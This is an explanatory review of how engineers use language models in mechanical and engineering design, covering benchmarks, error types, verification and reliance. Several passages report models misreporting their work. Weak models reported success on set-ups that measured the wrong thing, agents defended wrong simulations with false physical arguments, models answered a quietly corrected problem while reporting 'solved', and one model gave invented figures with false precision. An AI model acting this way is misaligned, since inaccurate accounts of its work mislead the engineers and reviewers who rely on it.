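# Engineers working with language models on hard design problems: dividing the work, reviewing it and deciding how far to rely on it

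## What does it mean to design with a language model?

Engineering design turns a need into instructions a workshop can build from: drawings, dimensions, materials, and calculations that show the thing will hold. Engineers have long done much of this in software. Computer-aided design (CAD) programs store the geometry, and simulation programs predict how a part will bend, heat up or shake. But an engineer still had to read the request, decide what was worth computing, type in the loads and judge whether the answer made sense.

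A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text and code. With tools attached it can also operate engineering software, and a model that works through a task in steps, responding to what each tool returns, is called an agent. In *Opportunities for Large Language Models and Discourse in Engineering Design*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2023) recognised early that such systems could take on some of the design work that people do through language. Their example was a bicycle, which nobody designs from scratch. A proposal that all manufacturers share one aerodynamic tube shape comes from background knowledge and argument, and a numerical optimiser would be unlikely to produce it.

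Engineers have adopted generative AI quickly. The best independent figures come from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 working-age Americans. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 63% of people in architecture and engineering occupations used generative AI for their job in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. These figures fluctuate, probably because each wave of the survey reaches few engineers, and they count any use at work, including emails. On design itself, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of workers who determine design specifications with others use it for that task. The time savings are still small. Workers' own estimates in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) put them at 3.2% of all working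 hours in architecture and engineering occupations in the second quarter of 2026, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. This fits the more than 30 interviews in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), in which the near-term gains were mostly in structured, repetitive work and in pulling data together.

### One bracket, from brief to release

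Suppose an engineer is designing an aluminium bracket to hold a 10 kg pump to the frame of a machine. The design begins with a brief, which states the problem and its goals, loads, dimensions, constraints and assumptions. This brief asks for a part that carries the pump, fits the frame's existing bolt holes and weighs less than 300 g. A model can turn a page of meeting notes into a list of requirements and search it for gaps and contradictions. In this case, the brief leaves out vibration.

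The next step is the concept, which might be a bent plate, a machined block, or a printed frame of thin struts. A model can propose dozens and give reasons for each. *TurboAgent* (2026) presents a system for designing turbines and compressors. It also reviews earlier work of this kind, including a study in which model-written aircraft concepts matched the quality of human engineers' concepts.

The engineer picks the bent plate, which now needs exact geometry. A model produces it by writing commands that a CAD program carries out. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice. Working from written descriptions, the model met every listed requirement in all twelve cases, taking 42 minutes on average for the simple ones and over an hour and a half for the complex ones.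 Some designs still had gaps where pieces should have joined, so meeting the listed requirements did not guarantee a working part. Changing a dimension later also caused problems. In one housing that the model had rebuilt as an editable part, increasing the depth added material that closed the existing holes. If the bracket had the same fault, thickening the plate would fill in the bolt holes.

The next step is simulation. Finite element analysis computes stress, heat or vibration in a part by dividing it into many small elements (a mesh) and solving the equations for all of them at once. Somebody has to specify the material, the load, where the bolts hold the part and how fine the mesh should be. *Focus and Modality* (McComb, Boatwright and Cagan, 2023) gives a program that checks on request whether a mesh suits the part as an example of AI as an engineering tool. *VFEAgent* (2026) describes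 a field that has moved on to agents that run the whole process of geometry, mesh, simulation and analysis.

Then a workshop makes a prototype, and a technician loads it, shakes it and measures how far it bends. A model can draft the test plan and compare the readings with the simulation, but the readings have to come from testing the metal prototype. At release, a responsible engineer approves the drawings and production starts. A model can assemble the paperwork for this step and check that the drawing and the calculation give the same plate thickness.

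Real projects loop back through these stages. Menold, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *Greater than the sum of our parts*, describe design as five recurring cycles: forming the team, defining the problem, conceptual design, embodiment design (giving a concept its real dimensions and materials) and value proposition (weighing alternatives against cost, safety and what users want). They see a use for AI in all five, from filling gaps in a team's knowledge to laying out trade-offs. In their account, people still frame the objectives, settle the trade-offs and decide when a computed result is good enough to act on. The paper is an essay by four design researchers and presents no data, so it suggests where AI could help but doesn't establish how well.

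### Two kinds of generative design

Generative design, in which software produces candidate designs from stated goals and constraints, is older than language models. In the older form, the engineer writes the problem down as a formula, which alone determines what counts as a better design. For the bracket, that means marking out the space the part may fill, specifying the bolts and the load, and asking for the stiffest part under 300 g. The program finds the stiffest part by minimising F × u, the load multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves. It shifts or removes material in small steps, recomputing F × u each time, until nothing improves.

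When engineers design with a language model, the model also interprets the brief and may write the geometry, the formula and the code. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of a language model with a conventional optimiser. The part was a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag struts that a balloon expands inside an artery. The metal strains most at the bends, and the task was to reduce that strain without narrowing the opened stent, making it shorten more or adding metal. GPT-6 Astra could set about 1,650 CAD values and run 15 simulations of roughly two hours each. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, started from the same design and was also allowed 15 simulations.

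Tosca, a shape-optimization program, lowered a stent's strain score by 10% within three simulations and then stopped improving it. A language model agent lowered the score by 32%, for $19 of model use. The original stent was almost a fifth narrower at the tips of its bends than along its struts, so the bending concentrated at the tips. Tosca moves points on the surface by small amounts and cannot change proportions such as the length of a strut. The agent made the struts a fifth longer, thickened the tips and removed metal from beside them.

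The agent's first change to the stent came from general knowledge of physics. In a separate trial, the researchers gave it the same numbers but removed the physics from the description, and it proposed a change that avoided a quirk of the simulation's supports without improving the stent. Its later changes drew on the results. When the researchers shuffled the strain figures between bends, the agent stopped targeting the bends that were actually under the most strain.

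The stent test used one model and two runs, and Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert with a different Tosca set-up might do well. Starting from a redesign that the model had proposed in a single call, Tosca improved the design by a further 14%. On a much smaller problem with four adjustable values, a good statistical search was competitive with the language models. An engineer who has a bracket with sound proportions and a clear formula still has good reason to use an optimiser. A language model is worth using when the proportions are wrong or nobody has written the formula yet.

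### More places for an error to enter

An optimiser can also go wrong if the engineer gives it the wrong load, but the engineer chose that load and can easily find it again. A language model working from a brief makes many more choices, most of them in code that nobody asked to see. It can misread a requirement or fill a gap with an unstated assumption. Its geometry can look right but have parts that don't connect, and the formula it writes to score designs can reward the wrong thing.

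Suppose the simulation program takes force in newtons, but the model's script gives it the pump's mass in kilograms, 10, instead of its weight in newtons, 98. The analysis runs and the coloured stress plot looks ordinary, but a true stress of 20 megapascals (MPa) comes out as 2. This is a silent error, one that neither stops the analysis nor makes the result look wrong.

For this reason, Starostina and colleagues gave the agent no control over the simulation set-up. When they asked six models to write a set-up for a bar whose best shape was already known, five produced a working study in most sessions. The weakest accepted set-ups that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. Formulas that people write also have loopholes. Two of three early answers from GPT-6 Astra made the stent longer, which reduced its percentage shortening without improving the design, so the researchers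 set the limit on shortening as an absolute length.

Small deviations also add up. Menold and colleagues compare the passage from need to requirement to code to result with a stack of machined parts that are each within tolerance but no longer fit together. For example, if a design takes six steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all six will be right only about 74% of the time. The remedy is a checkpoint, a planned point at which work stops until a person or a program has checked it. A checkpoint is less useful when the model that proposed a bracket also wrote the simulation used to test it, because both may contain the same misreading of the brief, which the simulation would then fail to reveal.

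Checking takes two forms that people often confuse. Verification checks whether a design or calculation meets its specification. The brief allows a stress of 60 MPa and a correct analysis gives 20, so the bracket passes verification. Validation checks whether the specification reflects the real need and the assumed physics matches the real world. If technicians stand on the bracket to reach a valve, an 80 kg person adds eight times the pump's weight, the stress goes far past 60 MPa, and the bracket fails even though the verification was correct.

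The stent study includes a step towards validation. The simulation used for scoring covered only the stent's expansion, so the researchers ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a fuller, independent simulation that included crimping the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal. The design had scored 25% better than the original, and in the fuller simulation it still improved on the original, with 14% less strain. Both figures come from simulations, not from tests on a physical stent.

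### What makes a problem hard

So far, one kind of calculation has been enough to check the bracket. Suppose the pump now runs at 3,000 revolutions a minute, shaking the bracket 50 times a second. An 8 mm plate carrying this pump might have a natural frequency (the rate at which it swings most readily) of 120 hertz, safely above 50. If the engineer halves the thickness to save weight, the stress rises fourfold, from 5 MPa to 20, because stress in a bent plate varies with one over the thickness squared. The plate still passes the stress check easily. But stiffness varies with the thickness cubed, so it falls to an eighth. Natural frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so it drops to about 42 hertz. That is close enough to the pump's 50 for the bracket to shake badly, which a stress check alone would not show.

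Engineers manage such problems by splitting them into modules, parts that one person or program can solve and check separately. Strength could be one module here and vibration another. The interface is what one module must supply to another, such as the plate's thickness and mass, with their units. Coupling is the dependence that remains between modules when a change in one alters the right answer in another, as when the thinner plate solved the weight problem but changed the vibration problem.

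Hard problems have much more of this, spread over several disciplines, with limits that conflict. One of the agent's first stent designs had much longer struts, which cut the strain by 15% but left the opened stent too narrow. The best design cleared that width limit by 0.003 mm. Briefs also leave things out, as this one left out vibration. Each attempt takes time, too. The fuller stent simulation took between 17 and 39 hours a run, so nobody could try a thousand variants and keep the best. A physical prototype usually takes longer.

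An engineer who doesn't have time to check all of a model's results has to decide which ones to accept unchecked. Trust is an attitude towards the model, while reliance is acting on its output. A model's error can end up in a finished part only if someone relies on it. An engineer who calls the model unreliable but pastes its stress figure into the release report is relying on it without trusting it. A colleague who admires the same model and recalculates the figure by hand anyway trusts it but relies on it very little.

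Calibrated reliance means relying on the model according to how often it is right on that kind of task and how serious an error would be. The engineer might accept the wording of a test plan after a quick read but recompute the load on the bolts every time. Having a good tool is not enough to produce this habit. McComb and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment with an AI system, not a language model, that designed bridges better than people did. Designers who worked with it did worse than designers without it, because the better designers relied on it too much and used too little of their own judgement.

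## What mistakes do language models make in engineering design?

An engineer deciding how far to rely on a model needs to know what it gets wrong and whether anyone would notice. If a model draws a 340 g bracket when the brief allows 300 g, the engineer can see the error in seconds from the CAD program's mass readout. An invented figure for the number of load cycles the metal can survive is harder to notice, because the report looks as complete as a correct one.

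*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts language models' design errors by kind. It introduces EngDesign, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks scored the same way) with 101 design tasks in nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analogue circuits, robotics and signal processing. Design tasks have many acceptable answers, so a program simulates each design and awards up to 100 points for the requirements it meets. Every task has a reference design that meets all its requirements, so none is impossible. Only 20 of the tasks are mechanical or structural, so EngDesign is a better guide to engineering in general than to the design of mechanical parts such as brackets.

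The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the tasks. That figure is out of date, but the models' errors are still informative. The researchers read the failed answers of three models and labelled the errors by hand. The table gives the share of each kind of error for two of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and adds how each might appear in the pump bracket.

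| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | In the bracket | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% | Checks strength but ignores metal fatigue from the pump's shaking | An engineer who knows about fatigue, or a long test |
| Violated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% | Weighs 340 g against a limit of 300 g | Comparing the design with the brief, line by line |
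| Textbook solution that does not fit | 15.9% | 10.5% | Uses the formula for a straight beam on a bent plate | A finite element analysis |
| Invented content | 12.4% | 13.2% | States a fatigue limit that has no source | Asking where the number came from |
| Arithmetic slip | 6.2% | 7.0% | Multiplies 10 by 9.81 and gets 89 | Recalculating |
| Spatial error | no separate label | no separate label | Puts the bolt holes on the wrong side of the bend | Fitting the part to the frame in CAD |

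One failed answer could receive several labels, and the percentages are shares of all labels. The third model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had larger shares for misapplied textbook solutions (18.8%) and arithmetic errors (9.0%), but its error types ranked in a similar order, and arithmetic was not the main problem for any of the models.

### From missing knowledge to misplaced parts

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are easy to spot. In *Opportunities and Risks of Incorporating LLMs in the Systems Engineering and Design*, Szajnfarber, Adeyeye and Pless recorded engineers using an early version of ChatGPT to design a robotic gripper for a handrail on the International Space Station. ChatGPT suggested magnets as one way to attach the gripper, and listed the handrail's aluminium as a consideration. Magnets don't stick to aluminium, so most engineers would reject the idea at once. An answer that leaves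 out fatigue in a vibrating bracket has the same kind of gap, but it is harder to spot because nothing in the answer points to what is missing.

Constraint violations should be the easiest errors to catch, because the brief states the rule. One EngDesign task was to specify the control signals for a simple processor. The prompt required every load from memory to update the condition codes, which are flags that later instructions use to determine what the processor does next. o4-mini's answer turned that update off. A processor built this way could load its data correctly but later act on an out-of-date flag. A program that checks the signals against the rules would catch this immediately, but a person reading pages of ones and zeros might miss it.

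A model can apply a correct textbook solution to a problem it doesn't fit. In one structural task, o4-mini had to arrange material in a region six units long and one unit high, filling at most a quarter of it, to make the structure as stiff as possible under a load. It also had to report F × u, the measure of stiffness used in the bracket's optimisation. Instead of running an optimiser, which is the right method, o4-mini used the formula for a solid beam, which gave 0.0153, and divided by 0.25 because only a quarter of the material would remain. It reported the answer, 0.061, as an optimisation result. This shortcut assumes that stiffness falls in proportion to the material removed, which isn't true of an optimised structure because its material is placed along the lines of greatest stress. Guo and colleagues labelled the answer as missing knowledge, a misapplied textbook solution and invention.

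An example in the prompt can mislead a model in the same way. The prompt for an amplifier task included a circuit with five transistors, meant only to illustrate the file format. A working amplifier needed about twenty, but the models often used fewer than ten because they stayed too close to the example. No model passed any of the analogue circuit tasks.

Invented values are more dangerous when they come with false precision. In a robotics task, o4-mini had to use a particular search algorithm to find the shortest route around obstacles for a vehicle that couldn't turn tightly. It calculated the straight-line distance from start to finish, 49.96 metres, without using the map, and estimated its error at about 0.05 metres. An engineer who saw only the final answer could take the precise figure and small error estimate as reasons not to check it.

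Every multiplication in the previous section's analysis was correct, but 10 kilograms was entered where the program needed 98 newtons. A model that does its calculations in code avoids arithmetic errors, but it can still enter the wrong quantity.

Spatial errors concern where things are and how they move. ChatGPT's gripper had two jaws on a lead screw, a threaded rod that moves a nut along as it turns. The description was fluent and covered guide rails, connection points and a motor, but both jaws would have moved in the same direction and never closed on the handrail. The engineer suspected this and asked ChatGPT, which agreed. The engineer then suggested fixing it with a single screw that had a left-handed thread for one jaw and a right-handed thread for the other.

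Szajnfarber and colleagues call such mistakes deceptive errors. A human novice struggling with a problem usually hesitates or writes something clumsy, which warns the reader, but ChatGPT sounded equally confident whether it was right or wrong. It also dropped constraints it had been given and reopened choices the engineer had already made. A participant with little knowledge of the field could not judge the answers independently, while a more experienced one corrected them and carried on. These preliminary results come from a few sessions, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

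### Repeated attempts

Guo and colleagues also let four models revise their work on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its previous design along with the score, the measured performance and the simulation logs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks, up from roughly a third on the first attempt, but the analogue circuits still failed.

This improvement depended on feedback that a real project may not have. The program giving the feedback already contained a correct simulation and the full list of requirements. For the bracket, somebody would first have to build that simulation, and if it used the wrong load, ten rounds of revision would fit the design to that load. Asking again without such feedback is less useful. OpenAI's o1 was the most consistent model, and it solved 62% of the tasks it had solved at least once in three independent tries all three times.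 An engineer who gets one good answer can't assume that the next similar request will go as well.

Newer models did better on the same tasks, but not by much. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran 92 of the tasks in February 2026. Without their own software added, Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 53.2 out of 100 from text alone and 56.9 when it could run code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse with code, falling from 51.9 to 49.4. These averages include partial credit, so they can't be compared with o3's 34% pass rate. The best average in the original study was 49.9, on the full set of tasks. Structures remained difficult, with Gemini 3 Pro averaging 27 from text and 31 with code.

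### Errors that run without warning

EngDesign shows what kinds of errors models make, but not how many errors would get past an engineer who only checks that the simulation runs. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark called MecEng in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*. In its 84 tasks, a model reads a description of a machine and writes a multibody simulation, which calculates how connected parts move. Fifty tasks have rigid parts and range from a falling weight to a four-wheeled car. The other 34 have parts that bend, and for these the model must also produce an exact three-dimensional shape and a mesh.

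Experts wrote a reference simulation for every task. A program converts the reference and the model's simulation into networks, with nodes for parts such as bodies, joints and loads, and links showing what is attached to what. It checks that the networks have the same number of nodes and links, then that they connect in the same way, and then that every mass, stiffness and position agrees. It also compares the calculated motion over time. A simulation with a hinge in place of a sliding joint fails the check on connections, while one with a wrong mass passes that check but fails the one on values. The researchers randomly varied the dimensions and other numbers to make 20 versions of each rigid task, or 1,000 tests per model.

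Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the rigid tasks, passing 91.4%, and GPT-5.2 passed 86.0%. The eight best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 73%. In 9.9% of their tests the simulation didn't run to the end, which any user would notice. In another 17.1% it ran normally but contained a mechanical error.

The same subtraction for Claude Opus 4.8 gives 0.3% visible failures and 8.3% hidden ones. The better model makes far fewer errors, but nearly all of its remaining errors are hidden. Because almost all of a strong model's simulations run, the fact that one runs is very little evidence that it is right, whereas with a weak model it is at least some evidence.

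Some of the hidden failures may be harmless. For example, a spring and a damper can be represented as one component or two. The machine behaves identically either way, but the networks differ, so the test counts as failed. A stricter count includes only the tests in which the calculated motion was wrong. For Claude Opus 4.8 that is 3.6%, still twelve times the share of simulations that failed to run.

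When Gerstmayr and colleagues reviewed the tasks that the best models had failed, they also found errors in their own task descriptions and reference simulations. They estimated that, on the rigid tasks, the best proprietary model exposed about as many human errors as it made itself. So when a model disagrees with an existing calculation, the engineer should check both.

Flexible parts were harder. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 65.4% of the machines that needed them, mostly because it had trouble with the shapes. It made 83% of the individual parts correctly, and a machine could need up to three. When all the parts were right, it assembled them correctly about 92% of the time. One of the hardest parts was a mounting bracket that needed a chamfer, or bevel, on certain edges. Even the strongest models had trouble picking the right edges. Claude Opus 4.8 never correctly made another chamfered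 part, a bearing block on a pedestal.

Many models made a subtler error when they had to stand a table on the floor. They raised it by the height of the legs, but the description put the origin of the coordinates at the centre of the tabletop, so they should have added half the thickness of the top. With 700 mm legs and a 30 mm top, the feet would end up 15 mm below the floor, which is easy to miss in a picture of the whole table.

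### Wrong physics in working code

A simulation can also look correct but solve the wrong equation. Suppose the bracket sits near a hot motor and the engineer wants its temperature. If the language model's code treats the bolted face as perfectly insulated when it should conduct heat into the frame, the program will still produce a smooth but incorrect temperature map.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, built a checker that detects when a simulation's input file describes the wrong physics. It works with MOOSE, an open-source simulation program in which the user describes the physics by listing standard building blocks, each of which adds a known term to the equation. The checker can therefore read the whole equation from the input file and compare it with the intended one without running the simulation. It accepted all 962 rewrites that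 left the physics unchanged. Of 1,313 edits that changed the physics, it flagged 1,286 and accepted none of the other 27.

The checker needs the intended equation, though. When Song and colleagues took it from the model's reading of the request, any misreading could end up in the "corrected" code. The checker's feedback was then worse than asking the model to check itself, but it became better than a self-check as the researchers corrected the misreadings.

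Tests that a model writes for its own code have a similar weakness. If a test accepts both correct and faulty programs, passing it is no evidence that the code is correct. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) grades models' tests for finite element programs by whether they accept a correct program and reject a faulty one.

Asking the model to explain itself can make matters worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended a wrong simulation with physical arguments that were sophisticated and consistent but false. Further prompting produced more elaborate justifications without correcting the physics. An engineer who doubts a result will learn more from a hand calculation or a case with a known answer than from a longer conversation.

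### Geometry that cannot be changed

A CAD file can produce the right shape and still be poorly designed, because engineers change dimensions constantly and a good file adjusts when they do. For example, a language model might centre a hole in an 80 mm wide plate by placing it 40 mm from the left edge. When an engineer widens the plate to 100 mm, the hole stays at 40 mm and is now off-centre. If the language model had defined the position as half the plate's width, the hole would have stayed centred.

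In *CADEngBench*, Singh and Dubey had five models write CAD code for 40 mechanical parts. Each part goes through four levels of checks: the code must run and produce a valid solid, the shape must be right, the part must stay sound when its dimensions change, and it must satisfy a physics formula. CADCoder, a model specialised in writing CAD code, produced valid solids for 39 of the 40 parts, but only 2 passed the check on changed dimensions and only 1 passed all four levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, did best, with 22 parts passing all four.

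The test was small, with 40 parts and five models, and stronger models have appeared since. But the housing that GPT-6 Astra rebuilt in the tests by Zou and colleagues had the same weakness. A drawing or a picture can't reveal this kind of error, so the engineer has to change a few dimensions and see what happens.

### Documents that read like an expert's

Errors in documents can do more damage than errors in geometry, because later work depends on the documents. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) studied the documents that define a large system before anyone designs it. They used a teaching case that a team of experts had written about a military ground robot, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an early Claude to write 52 short passages of the same documents.

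All three models first scored near zero on a program that rates the similarity of two sets of text from 0 to 1. After the researchers told the models how long each passage should be, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. Length was the main change, so the high scores were weak evidence that the content was right. When the researchers read the highest-scoring set themselves, they found three recurring faults.

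The first mistake is called premature requirements definition, which means fixing a detailed requirement when the document should only describe a need. When asked about the environment, the experts wrote that the robot must comply with environmental laws and treaties. The model wrote that the robot must work from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, with no analysis to support the numbers. More than half of the model's answers to 35 questions of this type had the same fault.

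The second kind of mistake was unsubstantiated estimates. The experts' cost limit for each robot was $0.60 million, while the model's was $383 million, more than the price of a fighter jet. For buying and running the whole fleet, the experts' limit was $3.5 billion and the model's was $25 million. The model's limit for one robot was therefore about fifteen times its limit for the whole fleet. A reader with no expertise in military budgets can see that these can't both be right, but has to compare the two answers to notice. Each one on its own had the correct format, the right jargon and a rationale.

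The third fault was a tendency to overspecify, or add plausible requirements that nobody asked for. In a passage on logistics, for instance, the model set an arbitrary number of hours that the robot must run without resupply.

Invented requirements are hard to catch later because verification checks the design against them. If a model adds "must operate at −20 °C" to the bracket's brief, the engineer may choose a more expensive seal or coating, and verification will confirm that the design meets the requirement. Only validation, which checks the design against what its users need, would show that the requirement shouldn't be there.

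The models in this study are several generations old, and Topcu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to newer ones. But unstated assumptions still cause problems. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, asked language models to choose the components for a quadcopter and for a small line-following robot. They then checked 30 of these designs against an explicit set of physical relationships and compatibility rules. They couldn't verify any of the 30 as feasible, though some might still have worked if built. The models were more useful when they wrote down the relationships and rules first, so that people could correct these before an optimiser chose the parts.

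### What has become rare by late 2026

Errors in arithmetic and basic set-up have become uncommon. In MecEng, five open-weight models averaged fewer than two errors in loads or gravity per 1,000 tests, but about 42 in the points where parts attach and 41 in mass or inertia (resistance to being turned). When the researchers switched on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, attachment errors fell to about 13 and mass or inertia errors to about 10. Errors in the settings of joints and springs fell less, from 40 to 28. Errors in starting speeds, mostly of rolling wheels, also persisted, though Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, made only three.

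Violated constraints made up about a third of the labels in 2025. The strongest agents can now avoid such violations, at least when a program identifies the rule they have broken. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 tasks, mainly in designing devices that guide light on a chip. In one of the 16 open-ended tasks, the device has to sort light by wavelength into four channels using tiny rings, each tuned by a heater. Better separation can take more power, and a heater can also warm the neighbouring ring. The agents could run a limited number of tests before submitting a design.

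GPT-6 Astra submitted valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, meaning they met every rule on geometry, connections, manufacturing and operating limits. Only two of them also reached at least 95% of each performance target. Weaker agents often broke the rules, and the worst produced only two valid designs. In the other ten tasks, agents had to recreate a published device from the paper describing it. Every agent's designs were valid, but no agent matched the required performance on more than three tasks. GPT-6 Astra and two other models tied for the best overall result, passing five of the 26 tasks (19.2%).

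The best models now have trouble balancing conflicting goals rather than obeying the rules. This failure is less dangerous because the engineer can see the shortfall in the simulation results. The low pass rate also doesn't show that engineers would do better, because the experts who confirmed that each open-ended task was solvable only had to produce a valid design, not meet every performance target.

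## Do models object to a faulty or incomplete brief?

A brief can contain requirements that contradict each other. Suppose it asks for an aluminium plate 200 mm long, 100 mm wide and 8 mm thick that weighs less than 300 g. Aluminium weighs 2.7 g per cubic centimetre, so a plate of that size weighs 432 g. A model that only has to calculate the stress doesn't need the weight limit, so it can return the correct stress for a plate that exceeds it.

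A model can solve a problem by accepting the given values and working forward from them. To notice a flaw, it also has to check whether those values can all be true together, which often takes a calculation that the question didn't ask for. A benchmark like EngDesign can't measure whether models notice flaws, because every task in it has a solution.

### Thirty problems with an impossible twin

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, measured both abilities with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is valid, and the other differs in a single value or assumption that makes it physically impossible. For example, a beam has to carry more than the load that collapses it, or a turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed. Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods, whose answers had to agree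 to one part in a million. A third program confirmed all the planted flaws in three of the five types of problem.

The researchers gave the pairs to 14 models from three providers in late September 2026. The models had no tools, and the prompt didn't warn them about flaws. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The researchers counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or the model withheld an answer.

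In one pair, a steel beam 7.8 m long rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. A load of 130 kilonewtons (kN) presses down 3.7 m from the left end, and a load of 510 kN presses down 6.2 m from the left end. The heavier load pushes the right end into the bed and tips the beam, so the left 2.15 m lifts clear of the bed and the left end rises 3.49 mm. A gauge at that end shows this rise in the valid version, but in the flawed version it shows a drop of 2.84 mm, which can't happen under those loads.

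Four models responded to the flawed version in four different ways:

- GPT-6 Astra calculated the rise, found that the gauge contradicted it and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but it set the gauge reading aside, gave the numbers for the lifted beam and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
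- Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and built its answer on it.

### Stating the flaw and still reporting "solved"

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems and none of the valid ones. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, though all 12 stated the flaw. In 11 of the 12, the model answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Eight of those 11 problems involved beams with a contradictory gauge. AI raters classified the replies and no human expert confirmed their labels, but separate numerical checks also showed that the 11 answers fitted a corrected problem.

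An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the correction and may agree with it, since a faulty gauge is a plausible explanation, but a program that reads only the status will pass the numbers on. In five of the 11 replies, even the field for giving a reason was empty, and the correction appeared only in the surrounding prose.

A model that solves problems well does not necessarily reject flawed ones. On 25 separate valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 only 7. Opus 4.8 solved the valid versions of 25 flawed problems but rejected only 5 of those 25, so difficulty with the mechanics doesn't explain why it missed the rest. Across the whole group, better solvers did tend to reject more flawed problems, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A high rejection count can also be misleading. The open-weight model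 gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Yang and Wang also tried 20 pairs of simpler, single-topic problems, and some of the best models missed flaws in them. GPT-6 Astra rejected 16 of the 20 and Opus 5 only 8. The seven strongest solvers missed 43 flaws between them, and in 25 of these cases the reply showed no sign that the model had examined the faulty premise. The same seven had no misses of that kind on the harder set. A hard problem may force a model to do the calculation that exposes the contradiction, while a simple one lets it go straight to a formula. But the two sets also contain different types of flaw, so difficulty may not be the reason.

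The same models were very good at finding errors when asked to look for them. Opus 4.8 found all 21 errors researchers had planted in worked solutions, but it rejected only 6 of the 20 simpler flawed problems when it had to solve them without a warning. When it was given a warning and a "flawed" option, it rejected 17.

Outside engineering, models can also notice flaws that their final answers don't reflect. *CausalT5k* (2026) tests models on faulty arguments about cause and effect. Five models detected the flaw in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then gave a final answer that ignored it.

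### Offering "flawed" as a reply

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a problem that a model has just repaired and solved. In a second round with four Anthropic models, Yang and Wang replaced it with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. The prompt still didn't tell the models to check for flaws. They also reran the original format over the same period for comparison. Each cell below gives the result with the original format, then with the new one.

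| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12, then 30 | 28, then 30 | 12, then 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9, then 30 | 24, then 19 | 8, then 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27, then 30 | 29, then 25 | 26, then 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0, then 15 | 11, then 7 | 0, then 7 |

The new format raised rejections of flawed problems to nearly 100%, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. False alarms explain only part of this drop. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems, while Sonnet 5.5 rejected none and still solved four fewer. For Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most flawed problems, the new format was no improvement overall.

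The size of the gain is uncertain, particularly for Opus 5. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original format, but only 12 when the researchers repeated the test about a day later. They couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether the model's results vary that much. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rejected few flawed problems with that format in both rounds, so their improvement is more convincing.

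A plain instruction to check the problem first may work as well as the new format. On nine of the pairs, five models rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems with neither change, 43 with only the instruction and 43 with only the new format. The runs took place at different times, so the equal scores don't prove that the two changes are equally effective.

### When the brief leaves something out

A contradiction in a brief can show up in the calculation, but a missing value usually doesn't, because any reasonable number completes the problem. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked a language model for a finite element model of a cube under compression, without stating its size, its material or the load. The language model immediately wrote a 193-line script for a 10 mm steel cube compressed by 0.5 mm, choosing all of these values without asking.

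The values don't make sense together. Squeezing a 10 mm cube by 0.5 mm shortens it by 5%. At the script's stiffness of 200,000 MPa, the stress in elastic steel would be about 10,000 MPa, far more than any structural steel can bear. An elastic analysis would still return a smooth stress plot.

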